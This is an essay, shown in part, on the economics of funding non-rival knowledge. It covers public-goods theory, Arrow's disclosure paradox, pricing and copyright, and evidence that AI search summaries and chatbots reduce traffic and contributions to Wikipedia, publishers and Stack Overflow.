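# Paying for knowledge that cannot be sold: public and collective funding of information in the AI era

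## Why can useful knowledge go unfunded?

Producing knowledge takes labour, equipment and time, and most of the cost comes before anyone uses the result. An agency that compiles a database of drug side effects pays this fixed cost once, whether ten people consult the database or ten million. The marginal cost, or the cost of serving one more user, is close to zero for anything distributed as a digital file. Knowledge is therefore cheap to share but awkward to fund. Economists study this problem as part of the theory of public goods, which has nineteenth-century roots and took its modern form in a paper Paul Samuelson published in 1954. Patents, subscriptions, advertising, university salaries and government grants are partial solutions. AI has reopened the question of how to fund knowledge by changing both what it costs to produce and how its producers earn money.

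### What kind of good knowledge is

A theorem is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A grain of rice is rival because only one person can eat it. Thomas Jefferson illustrated non-rivalry in 1813 with a candle, which can light another person's candle without leaving its owner in the dark. The economist Paul David borrows the image in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (2003), but adds that teaching someone to read the periodic table may be expensive. Once they can read it, they can keep using it at no further cost to themselves or anyone else.

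Goods also differ in whether they are excludable, meaning that the producer can withhold them from people who do not pay. Samuelson's definition of a public good used only non-rivalry. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959, and economists now usually keep the term "public good" for things that are both non-rival and hard to withhold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Non-rival things that a seller can withhold, such as a film in a cinema, are called club goods. Whether a good is excludable can change with technology and law. Analogue radio reached anyone with a receiver, while digital broadcasters can shut out non-subscribers.

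Sellers can keep some kinds of knowledge from non-payers more easily than others. The owner of a dataset can require a login and answer queries one at a time, so that most customers never hold a full copy. This excludes non-payers fairly well, though a customer who does copy the whole dataset can pass it on. A newspaper can put an investigation behind a paywall, but the valuable part is often a single sentence, such as "the minister took the money", which readers repeat. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) treat news as a public good because the people readers talk to get at least part of an expensive investigation for free.

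A proof is harder to withhold than either. Mathematicians will not accept a theorem unless they can read the proof, so an author who wants credit has to publish it, and then anyone can build on the result. Even announcing a result without its proof helps others because, as David observes, knowing that something can be done is a step towards finding out how.

The person who hears about the minister over dinner receives a spillover, a benefit to someone who did not pay for the work. If that person would have been willing to pay for the news but leaves paying to others because the news will arrive anyway, they are free-riding.

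### When a piece of knowledge is worth its cost

With bread the test is individual: a loaf is worth baking if the person who eats it values it at more than it costs. A non-rival good serves everyone at once, so their values have to go into one sum. This is the core of Samuelson's 1954 paper, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". He was asking how much of a good to provide, and his condition concerns one more unit of it:

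MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT

Each person's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of other goods they would give up for one more unit of the good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the amount of other goods society must give up to produce that unit. If the sum of everyone's MRS is larger than the MRT, more of the good is worth producing.

A single report or proof is more often a yes-or-no matter, and then the condition gets simpler. Write vᵢ for the most that person i would pay to have the thing, and F for its fixed cost. If serving users costs nothing, it is worth producing when

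v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > F

Suppose a database has one million potential users, who value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $4. The average is $2, so the total value is $2 million. If the fixed cost is $1.5 million, building the database yields $2 million of benefit from $1.5 million of resources, whether users, taxpayers or a foundation pay. Building it is worthwhile at any fixed cost below $2 million. At $2.1 million it would be a waste, even though some users value it highly.

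The condition does not depend on excludability. Even if a paywall could keep out everyone who doesn't pay, the database would still be worth $2 million if everybody could use it. A seller who charges everyone the same price can collect only part of that sum, and must turn some users away to do so, even though serving them would cost nothing.

The condition also doesn't determine who gains. If all the potential users split the $1.5 million equally, each owes $1.50, which is more than the database is worth to 375,000 of them. If each instead pays 75 cents per dollar of value, everyone who values it at all comes out ahead. Samuelson kept the ethics of distribution separate from the economics and assumed that somebody had already settled the right taxes and transfers. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts that Julius Margolis objected in 1955 that this assumed away the crux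 of the problem. Stephen Enke, another early critic, complained that few of the things governments provide are collective in Samuelson's sense, since a highway or a library serves each user better when fewer others use it. Samuelson conceded that he had described an extreme case. Knowledge is closer to that extreme than most of Enke's examples, because a million people can consult a database without getting in one another's way if the servers have enough capacity.

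### Why nobody acts on the sum

In the example, the database is worth at most $4 to any one user. When deciding whether to buy, the user who values it at $4 compares the price with that amount and does not count what the database is worth to the other 999,999 users.

In a two-person example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bob and Sally each value a good at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does: he gets 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and 0 instead of −50 if she doesn't. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays, and they go without a good that would have left both better off. With a million people, the temptation not to pay is greater, because one person's few dollars will almost never decide whether the project goes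 ahead.

Billing people according to what they say the database is worth to them does not solve the problem, because they can pay less by understating its value. Under the 75-cent rule, a user who values the database at $4 owes $3 if they report that truthfully, but only 75 cents if they claim a value of $1. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson: "It is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals." Samuelson had shown that a best level of provision exists but, as Hammond points out, he had no workable method for finding it.

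People usually contribute something, although the theory, taken literally, predicts that nobody will. Experimenters have tested this prediction many times with a simple game. Ten students, say, receive €10 each and decide privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each euro put in returns only 20 cents to the giver, so a purely selfish player keeps everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that total contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the level that would be best for the group, and that they decline as the game is repeated, though never to zero. Even so, raising 60% of a database's fixed cost does not reliably produce 60% of the database.

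### How much a piece of knowledge can be worth

People sometimes call the usefulness of knowledge unbounded, which is partly right, because the sum on the left of the condition grows with every new user, every year of use and later discoveries. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that each new idea can be combined with existing ones, so where there are 100 already, the next one adds 100 possible pairs. Most of those pairs will be useless, but the argument holds if a few are useful.

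All the same, "unbounded" can only mean that nobody knows the ceiling in advance. The value of any given piece of knowledge is finite. There are only so many people, each would give up only so much for it, and a good deal of knowledge goes stale. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet build staleness into their model of the news, where the stock of truthful information Q grows with new reporting I and loses a constant fraction δ of itself over time:

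dQ/dt = I − δQ

Suppose the database is worth $200,000 to its users in the first year and, as it goes stale, a tenth less each year than the year before. Its yearly value never reaches zero, but the total over all years is limited to $200,000 ÷ 0.1, or $2 million. The total in the example could be a lifetime sum of this kind. A proof does not go stale in the same way, but if somebody else would have found it ten years later, the first author contributed ten years of earlier use.

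Plenty of knowledge is not worth the cost of producing it. An exact count of the pebbles on a beach is non-rival and free to share, but it would not justify a year's salary. The large spillovers from knowledge in general therefore do not show that a particular project deserves money. Someone has to estimate that project's total benefits, usually with poor information.

### Nelson and Arrow on research

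Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow applied this reasoning to research a few years after Samuelson's paper. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Nelson argued that basic research makes later inventions possible, and that the range of those inventions is often wide and impossible to predict. A company that pays for the research can expect to use only the applications in its own line of business, while everyone else gets the rest. Because the company weighs the full cost against only its own share of the benefit, it turns down work that would easily pass Samuelson's test. Nelson concluded that basic findings should be public, and that universities and public laboratories were generally better places for such work than company laboratories because they publish.

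In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) expected a free-enterprise economy to invest too little in research, especially basic research, because research is risky, producers cannot keep the knowledge they produce to themselves, and knowledge has increasing returns in use.

Information is non-rival, so more people can use it without adding to the cost of producing it. Arrow calls this increasing returns in use. The ideal price of existing information is therefore zero, or whatever it costs to transmit. Any higher price excludes some people who would benefit, so a producer who judges by demand will underestimate what the work is worth.

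Arrow illustrates how hard it is to hold on to information with the example of a metal that elaborate tests show can resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason is using the discovery. So is another inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals, and so are the people who benefit from what that inventor finds. Patent laws that charged them all would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". Selling the information directly is no easier, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Where buyers can copy and resell information, competition drives its price towards the cost of copying, which is close to zero. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) takes this as its starting point.

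Arrow showed that even an inventor with perfect control over an invention would have too little incentive to pursue the largest advances. If the invention cuts a competitive industry's costs slightly, the inventor can charge a royalty equal to the entire saving. But if it cuts costs drastically, the most profitable royalty still leaves prices lower than before, so some of the benefit goes to buyers instead of the inventor.

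Risk makes the underfunding worse. Arrow imagined an economy in which people could trade contracts on every contingency, such as one that delivers wheat only if the rains are good. A firm there could sell off its risks in advance and choose projects on expected return alone. Real economies have only parts of such a market, mainly insurance and company shares. Insurance works badly for research because insurers cannot distinguish bad luck from slack effort. A policy that paid out whenever a laboratory failed to find a drug would leave the laboratory with little reason to look. A large company can spread its risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

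Suppose a project costs $600,000 and has an even chance of producing the $2 million database. Its expected value is $1 million, so a funder with hundreds of such projects should back it. A small laboratory that would go bankrupt if the project failed may well decline because of the risk, even if someone has promised it the full $2 million on success, so that it would lose nothing to spillovers.

Nelson later came to think that even this treatment of risk was too simple. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he writes that he and Arrow had both treated uncertainty as well-behaved probabilities, when in many real cases the people involved had not even imagined the path that events took. For example, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley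 to new physics and a Nobel Prize. An investor probably could not have priced that beforehand.

He also revised his assumption that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, which had turned out to be wrong. And he grew impatient with explanations of universities as a mere response to "market failure", since showing that markets do a job badly does not explain why some other institution does it well. Arrow had seen part of this difficulty in 1962. He wanted government or some other nonprofit body to finance research, but he could suggest little more than looking at past rates of return to decide how much to spend.

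Markets can underinvest in research and still fund a lot of it. *R&D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that private firms do more than governments to supply research and development, despite spillovers. This is partly because an owner who plans to retire still cares about the company's long-term prospects, which affect its sale price. The argument is compatible with Nelson and Arrow's theory, in which firms underinvest when the benefits go to others. Drug development largely fits this theory. For-profit companies do nearly all of it but rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research, according to *A Science Funding Contrarian* in Issues in Science and Technology.

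### Races for the same result

Markets can also spend too much on one piece of knowledge. If two teams each spend $1.5 million building the same database, together they spend $3 million on something worth $2 million, although it would have been worth building once. If the slower team would have finished a year later, the faster one has added only a year of use, worth $200,000 on the figures above. But the winner may take the whole reward, which can make it profitable to spend heavily on finishing first. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that societies generally produce too little information, but they acknowledge that some spending buys only a head start or a share of someone else's profits.

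Academic science has the same problem, even though researchers aren't competing for profits. David notes that a second miner's ton of coal earns about as much as the first, but a second paper reporting the same finding earns its author very little, so researchers race to publish first. This overspending can coexist with the underfunding that Nelson and Arrow described. For example, several teams may pursue the same prominent result while nobody pays to maintain the dataset they all use.

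Some duplication is worth funding. A repeated finding checks the original, which matters when research is often wrong. Arrow also saw a case for backing many different approaches at the start, when nobody can tell which is promising, and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in. That requires projects to share what they learn, which teams racing for a prize have good reason not to do.

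## Why not leave producers to sell knowledge?

Publishers, drug companies and software firms have long made money from knowledge, even though it is cheap to copy, by finding something they can withhold from people who do not pay. What they can withhold is often not the most useful part, so sales fund some kinds of knowledge well and others hardly at all.

### What producers can charge for

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to make and sell an invention, usually for 20 years from the application, in return for publishing how it works. This suits new drugs, because competitors cannot sell the same molecule. But patents do not cover theorems or laws of nature, and a rival who reads the patent and thinks of a different molecule owes nothing. Negative results earn nothing either, because they give the company no product to sell. A company that learns a compound is useless could save other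 laboratories years by publishing the result, but it may prefer to let its rivals waste their time. In Arrow's account, basic research is the least likely to be rewarded, because its results are only inputs to further research and tend to make money for the firm that paid for them only if other firms cannot use them.

Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its facts or ideas. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled in Feist v. Rural that a publisher could copy the listings from another company's telephone directory, because collecting facts does not make someone their author, however much work it takes. The European Union gives databases a separate 15-year right, but in the United States the maker of a drug side-effects database has to rely mostly on logins and contracts. Copyright does not protect style either. An AI system can imitate an author's tone without reproducing any identifiable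 work, and *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that such outputs typically do not infringe copyright. Authors can sell licences to AI companies, but the fee depends partly on how much those companies can legally use without a licence.

Secrecy protects a manufacturing process that customers cannot work out from the product, at least until employees who know it change jobs. But it also keeps the process from firms that might make better use of it. The owner of a secret can sometimes profit by trading on it instead. For example, someone who discovered that a best-selling drug was dangerous could bet against the manufacturer's shares before publishing the finding. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, saw private gains from superior information as counteracting underinvestment. But these gains bear little relation to the knowledge's value to society.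 Learning a company's results an hour before everyone else can be very profitable without benefiting anyone else.

Subscriptions bring in money only while the paywall keeps out people who don't pay. Pearce's *Who really pays to produce information?* reports a Canadian study by Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen in which AI models covered the content of paywalled news stories almost as often as the content of free ones (64% against 70%). For most stories, the models found a free version elsewhere. Advertising needs no paywall, but advertisers pay for attention, so a site earns more from a reader who spends an hour on celebrity photographs than from one who spends ten seconds learning that two drugs are dangerous together.

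Producers can also bundle knowledge with something easier to sell. Harold Demsetz's *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights* (1964) gives the example of shopping centres that offer free parking and recover the cost through the price of their goods. Charging each driver might cost more than building a few extra spaces for people who don't shop. Similarly, a chip maker sells its research inside the chip, and the owner of the side-effects database might sell it as part of a hospital's prescribing software. Bundling works best when the value of the product closely follows the value of the knowledge. Theorems can rarely be bundled with such a product. Universities do pay mathematicians to teach, which leaves them some time for proofs, but Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident".

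### One price for the database

Suppose, in the seller's favour, that the paywall on the database is perfect and that its million potential users know exactly what they are getting. At a price of p dollars, everyone who values it at more than p buys it. With valuations spread evenly from $0 to $4, revenue in millions of dollars is

p × (1 − p/4)

The seller's best single price is $2, which brings in $1 million from half a million buyers. Charging $1 or $3 would bring in $750,000. The other half million people value the database at $1 each on average, so turning them away loses $0.5 million of value and saves nothing. The buyers value it at $3 on average and pay $2, which leaves them $0.5 million better off in total.

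At a fixed cost of $1.5 million, the seller would lose $500,000 and so does not build the database, although it is worth $2 million. The seller also would not build it at any other fixed cost between $1 million and $2 million. Below $1 million the seller builds it, but half the potential users still go without. Arrow was describing this underuse when he wrote that property rights cause information to go underused "precisely to the extent" that they succeed in rewarding the inventor. A government can avoid the underuse by buying a patent and letting everyone use the invention, which economists call a patent buyout, but it then has to fund the purchase.

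### Selling what the buyer has not seen

Real buyers often do not know what they are getting. Suppose a chemist offers a manufacturer a cheaper way of making a dye. If the chemist explains the method, the manufacturer can use it without paying. If the chemist refuses, the manufacturer has only the chemist's word that it is worth anything. Arrow noticed this difficulty in selling information, and it is now known as his disclosure paradox. With a patent, the chemist can explain the method and sue anyone who uses it without paying. Without such protection, Arrow thought, buyers might go by what similar information had been worth on average, and so undervalue the best of it.

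Firms have found ways around the paradox, but all of them have drawbacks. Some firms sign non-disclosure agreements, or show a working prototype and hide the mechanism. *The challenge of contracting for technological information* (Zeckhauser, 1996) describes Johnson–Grace, a small company that supplied America Online with image-compression software. It resisted giving customers its source code, and some potential customers were reluctant to explain their own systems well enough for the software to run on them. For a while Johnson–Grace would not discuss one product with Microsoft, because knowing that such a product was possible might have prompted Microsoft to build one. America Online bought the company in 1996. Such mergers are a common solution, but they are impractical for a database owner with a million users.

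A buyer may understand an invention perfectly and still know less than the seller about what it will earn. In Zeckhauser's example, a patent is worth between 0 and 1 to its owner, who knows the figure, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer, who does not. Suppose the buyer offers 0.6. The owner accepts only if the patent is worth less than 0.6 to the owner. Patents below that value are worth 0.3 to the owner on average, and so 0.45 to the buyer, who therefore expects to lose 0.15. Every other positive offer also loses money on average, so no sale takes place, even though the patent is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

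These problems affect the database less than most knowledge, because its owner can let people try a few queries before they pay. Someone selling a single fact can't offer a sample without giving the fact away.

### How much of the value innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, using data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When a new technique cuts a firm's costs, the firm can at first hold its price and keep the savings as profit. As competitors catch up, the price falls and the gain passes to customers. Nordhaus used productivity growth to measure how fast costs were falling, and compared this with changes in prices and profits. He put the innovator's initial share at around 7% and judged that it shrank by about a fifth each year. Over the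 life of an innovation, with later years discounted, that comes to 2.2%.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast the innovator's share shrinks, which is hard to observe. Some of the productivity growth attributed to innovation may also have other causes, in which case the estimate of the innovators' share is too low. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on capital, so 2.2% is not the fraction of their costs that innovators recover.

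A low share also does not prove that firms invest too little. A company that keeps 2% of an enormous benefit may have ample reason to invest, while the database seller could collect half the potential value and still be right not to invest. The estimate supports the more modest claim that most of the value of innovation goes to people other than the innovator, so a producer's profits are a poor guide to what the work was worth.

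### Compared with what?

Flaws in the market for knowledge don't show that another way of funding it would do better. *Information and Efficiency* (Demsetz 1969) made this point in reply to Arrow. It called Arrow's case for public or nonprofit funding an example of the "nirvana approach", which compares a real institution with a perfect one. *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech by a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), retells George Stigler's illustration. The judge of an opera competition hears the first singer, notices some flaws, and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

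Demsetz also thought that Arrow had mistaken costs for failures. He argued that if insuring research makes researchers try less hard, that is a cost of insurance like any other. Mining companies leave iron ore in the ground when digging it up costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. He added that officials may dislike risk as much as business people do, and that politicians particularly dislike the risk of losing office.

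The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account, goes further and calls the absence of many markets for risk a market success, because markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. Yet the same chapter treats the existence of US rice subsidies as evidence that government is inefficient, which is inconsistent. If a market might be missing for a good reason, a government programme might also exist for a good reason, and judging either requires examining its costs.

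Demsetz was right to ask for the comparison, and the database is an easy case. Suppose that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents, because taxes discourage work and trade. The database then costs $1.8 million in all and yields $2 million if everyone can use it, which is slightly better than a market that builds nothing. If some of the databases an agency funds turn out to be worthless, the agency has to choose well nine times out of ten to break even. If the fixed cost were $1.1 million, which is still too much for a seller charging one price to recover, the agency would have to choose well only about two times in three.

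Whether real agencies choose that well is a factual question. Arrow himself cited an argument that governments avoid risky research and centralise too much. But a proof or a negative result may have no seller at all, and then even a rather clumsy funder can be an improvement.

### What prices reveal

Markets also produce information that an agency would struggle to get. People who pay for something give good evidence that they want it. Demsetz explained this in 1964 with the example of a bridge that one more driver can cross at no cost. Without a toll, nobody learns whether drivers value the bridge enough to justify replacing it when it wears out, or building another closer to some of them, even though free crossing looks efficient. "Is not valuation information one of the most important public goods?" he asked. He doubted that voting would supply this information, because a vote shows how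 many people want something but not how much.

This is a serious advantage, because a committee might conceivably fund an exact count of the pebbles on a beach, which would sell no copies. But while a database is probably worth building if its revenue covers the fixed cost, it may still be worth building if revenue falls short. In the example, judging by the $1 million in sales would lead to the wrong decision. Prices also give more weight to the wishes of people with more money, and they don't reflect uses that nobody has thought of yet.

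An owner could find out what users would pay by offering different prices to small random groups for a month, and then open the database to all. The trial would show more about demand than years of sales at $2. Demsetz himself recommended charging only where the information gained is worth more than the cost of excluding people and collecting payment. For goods that sellers cannot withhold cheaply, he accepted that taxation may be the most practical way to fund them.

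### Charging different people different prices

The seller's trouble came from having a single price. If the seller knew what each user would pay, and charged each of them just under that amount, everyone would get the database and revenue would be close to $2 million. No seller knows that much, but many charge hospitals more than students. A few well-chosen prices go a long way, provided that every user pays the highest one they are willing to pay:

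| Prices | Revenue | Users turned away | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 million | 500,000 | $500,000 |
| $1.33 and $2.67 | $1.33 million | 333,000 | $222,000 |
| $1, $2 and $3 | $1.5 million | 250,000 | $125,000 |

The database covers its cost if the seller charges three prices. Lecture notes from Clemson Economics (2000) defend Demsetz's view that private sellers can supply such goods, and argue that there is no uniquely efficient way to price them. In this example, a seller who knew what the database was worth to each user could cover the $1.5 million with many different sets of prices, without turning anyone away.

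Charging users different prices is probably the best answer that markets have, and it often works for databases, journals and software. But it is hard to sort users by what they would pay. Someone who would pay $3 has an incentive to pose as someone who would pay $1, and may buy a cheap copy from someone else. The three prices only just cover the fixed cost, so the seller falls short if a few users do this or if checking who is a student costs anything. To sort customers better, the seller has to collect more information about them, which some will resent. Charging different prices also doesn't help fund knowledge that a seller cannot withhold.

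### Does cheaper production call for shorter copyright?

Copyright is a compromise between paying authors and letting people use what they write. If AI makes works cheaper to produce, authors need less revenue to cover their costs, so perhaps copyright could be shorter. Pollock (2007), in *Forever Minus a Day?*, set out the reasoning in a model written with earlier digital technology in mind. Total welfare W depends on the number of works N and the strength of copyright S. In his notation, where subscripts stand for rates of change, the best strength satisfies

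N_S × W_N + W_S = 0

The product N_S × W_N is the value of the extra works that slightly stronger copyright produces. W_S is negative and measures the harm from restricting use of all the other works.

When production gets cheaper, more works are made. An additional work is then worth less, because people already have more to choose from, and copyright restricts more works. Both effects favour weaker copyright. But society also gains more from each new work when it costs less to make, which is a reason to encourage more of them. Pollock thought this was unlikely to outweigh the first two effects, but admitted that it ruled out a general statement. His result, that optimal copyright falls as production gets cheaper, needs extra conditions. The weakest of them, that the benefit of strengthening copyright rises with production costs, comes close to assuming the result. In a revised version,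 Pollock claimed only that optimal copyright is "likely to fall".

The database illustrates both the argument and its weak point. Suppose the owner has the sole right to sell it for T years, while its yearly value starts at $200,000 and falls by a tenth each year, as before. A single price captures half of this, so total revenue, ignoring interest, is

$1 million × (1 − 0.9ᵀ)

If AI cuts the fixed cost to $750,000, the owner needs 14 years to recover it. If the cost falls to $500,000, seven years are enough, and after that everyone can use the database for free. But AI may also make copying cheaper. If copies take a quarter of the sales, the owner needs eleven years instead of seven to recover the $500,000. If they take half, revenue never quite reaches that amount, so no copyright term is long enough, though stricter enforcement might still let the owner recover the cost.

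Pollock treated the cost of copying separately for this reason. Cheaper copying can hurt producers, but copiers sometimes have to buy an original first, and free copies can advertise a work. Given these opposing effects, he relied on the observation that total output had risen. Total output is a risky guide to the effects of AI, because AI can cut the cost of writing an article much more than the cost of the investigation behind it. The number of articles could rise while investigations become rarer. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* finds something similar in a model of AI systems trained on existing works. As the stock of works grows, no single work remains essential, unless originality is so uneven that even a huge collection contains some works unlike the rest.

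Using data on books and recordings, Pollock estimated the best copyright term at about 14 years, and a 2008 revision of *Forever Minus a Day?* put it at about 15. He also cites an estimate of seven years by Boldrin and Levine, and an argument by Liebowitz and Margolis that the US term, the author's life plus 70 years, might not be too long. The last decades of such a term probably add little incentive to produce a work today. In the database example, the first 14 years bring in 77% of all the revenue the owner could earn, and everything after the fiftieth year brings in half of one percent. This is a good reason to shorten very long terms, with or without AI. Shorter terms would make little difference to newspapers, though, because copyright never covered the facts they uncover, and most of their stories lose their value within days.

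## Is AI reducing the knowledge people share freely?

Much useful knowledge is free to the public. Volunteers write Wikipedia, programmers answer strangers' questions on the forum Stack Overflow, and many news sites are free to read and funded by advertising. All of these sites depend on visitors, who see the advertisements, donate, or contribute content. An AI answer system, meaning a chatbot or search feature that answers a question directly, can use the sites' work without sending them visitors.

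Whether this leaves the public with less knowledge depends on how many people visit the sources, how much money reaches the producers, and how much new knowledge they produce. These can change separately, though people often confuse them. If the government funded the drug side-effects database, the database could lose half its visitors to a chatbot without losing any funding, and doctors might check side effects more often than before. A newspaper that loses half its readers will probably have to lay off reporters, though perhaps not for a year or two.

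There is strong evidence, including a randomised experiment, that visits to websites have fallen. The evidence on income comes mostly from a few scattered company reports. Contributions of new knowledge to Stack Overflow have collapsed, but researchers have not found a comparable fall anywhere else.

### Visits

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that usually appear above the ordinary search results. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) measured their effect in an experiment with 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. A random 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style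 search.

About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times on average, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people whose overview the extension had hidden. Agarwal and Sen later revised the reduction to 39.8%. With the overview visible, 72% of these searches ended without such a click, compared with 54% when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the overviews caused the difference. Across all searches, the reduction was smaller, from 0.64 clicks to 0.52, or about 19%.

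Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Links inside the overviews did little to offset it, since they produced only about 8% of clicks. In the experiment, the visitors who still clicked through stayed no longer than other visitors, although Google has argued that they are more valuable to websites.

Users did not seem to gain much from the overviews. In a survey at the end of the experiment, the two groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it almost identically. More than 95% of each group had noticed no change to the search page or were not sure. Overviews may save a few seconds at a time, which people would hardly remember two weeks later, and the survey did not test whether people found correct answers. The experiment also left out phones. People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per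 search, and were less satisfied, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

An earlier observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The experiment suggests that this gap is not only because overviews appear on questions where people click less anyway. With the overviews hidden, searches that would have had one averaged 0.61 clicks, close to the 0.66 for other searches.

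The loss to a whole website is smaller than the loss on a single search, because Google shows overviews only for some questions and introduced them at different times in different countries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the different introduction dates to study Wikipedia. They compared search traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, and found that the English articles lost traffic relative to the others after overviews arrived in the United States. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, puts the loss at about 5% of visits from search engines, and reports that Google disputes the measure. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, so the loss among people who saw overviews was presumably larger. But overviews were not assigned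 at random, so something else that affected only the English articles could explain part of the loss.

Wikipedia's total readership has also fallen. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, reported that human page views were down roughly 8% from the year before, according to Pew Research Center. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation calls the decline "a structural shift" but gives no newer percentage. Nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived through Google, according to the plan. The Foundation aims to keep the drop in page views from Google under 10% by the end of December 2026, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper.

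The 8% figure simply compares two years, so it includes everything that changed between them. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Foundation's board, points out that page views fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025 while the number of internet users rose by 83%. Henner thinks that younger people are losing the habit of reading articles, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". The counts are also imprecise. Bots viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025, and Henner suspects that the filters miss enough of them to inflate the apparent size of the human audience.

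### Money

Fewer visits should mean less income for sites that sell advertising, and some advertising companies have reported this. Index Exchange, which runs auctions for advertising space, had fewer advertisements to place in 2025 on 69% of its publishers' sites, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Teads, another advertising company, told investors that page views across its publishers had fallen by 10% to 15% in the third quarter of that year, and that higher advertising prices had not made up for the fall. In April 2026 Bauer Media announced that it would close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs. It cited three pressures, one of which included AI Overviews.

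These losses are real, but nobody has worked out how much of them AI caused, and publishers whose income held up had less reason to make announcements. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on the advertisements in Google's own results, although they measured this less precisely. Overviews therefore seem to take visitors from outside websites without doing much harm to Google's advertising.

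Wikipedia carries no advertising. It raises money largely through donation banners, and about 7.7 million people donate. In its plan, the Wikimedia Foundation warns that lower visibility will reduce revenue, but it gives no figure for any loss so far.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, has a similar weakness, because some of its makers earn their income from products they advertise to users of the free version. The best-known example is Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, wrote in January 2026 that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. He had just laid off three-quarters of the engineering team. Developers had been finding Tailwind's paid products through the documentation, which they no longer needed to read once a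 coding assistant could write the code for them. AI may also have hurt sales directly, since it can produce ready-made page elements like those Tailwind sells. This evidence comes from one company's account of its own business.

### The collapse of Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a programmer posts a problem, other programmers answer it, and anyone who meets the same problem later can read the exchange. At its peak, in March 2014, users posted 207,204 questions in a month. In June 2026 they posted 1,076 and in July 1,442, according to the figures PPC Land took from the site's public database:

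| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to disappear, so the true fall is probably slightly steeper.

Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. But the earlier decline was far too slow to explain the drop that followed. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, users would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

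Moderation is another possible cause. Stack Overflow had a reputation for being unkind to beginners, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. But as PPC Land notes, researchers had documented the problem years before ChatGPT, when the site still received well over a million questions a year. Unfriendly moderation may have made people quicker to leave once they had somewhere else to ask.

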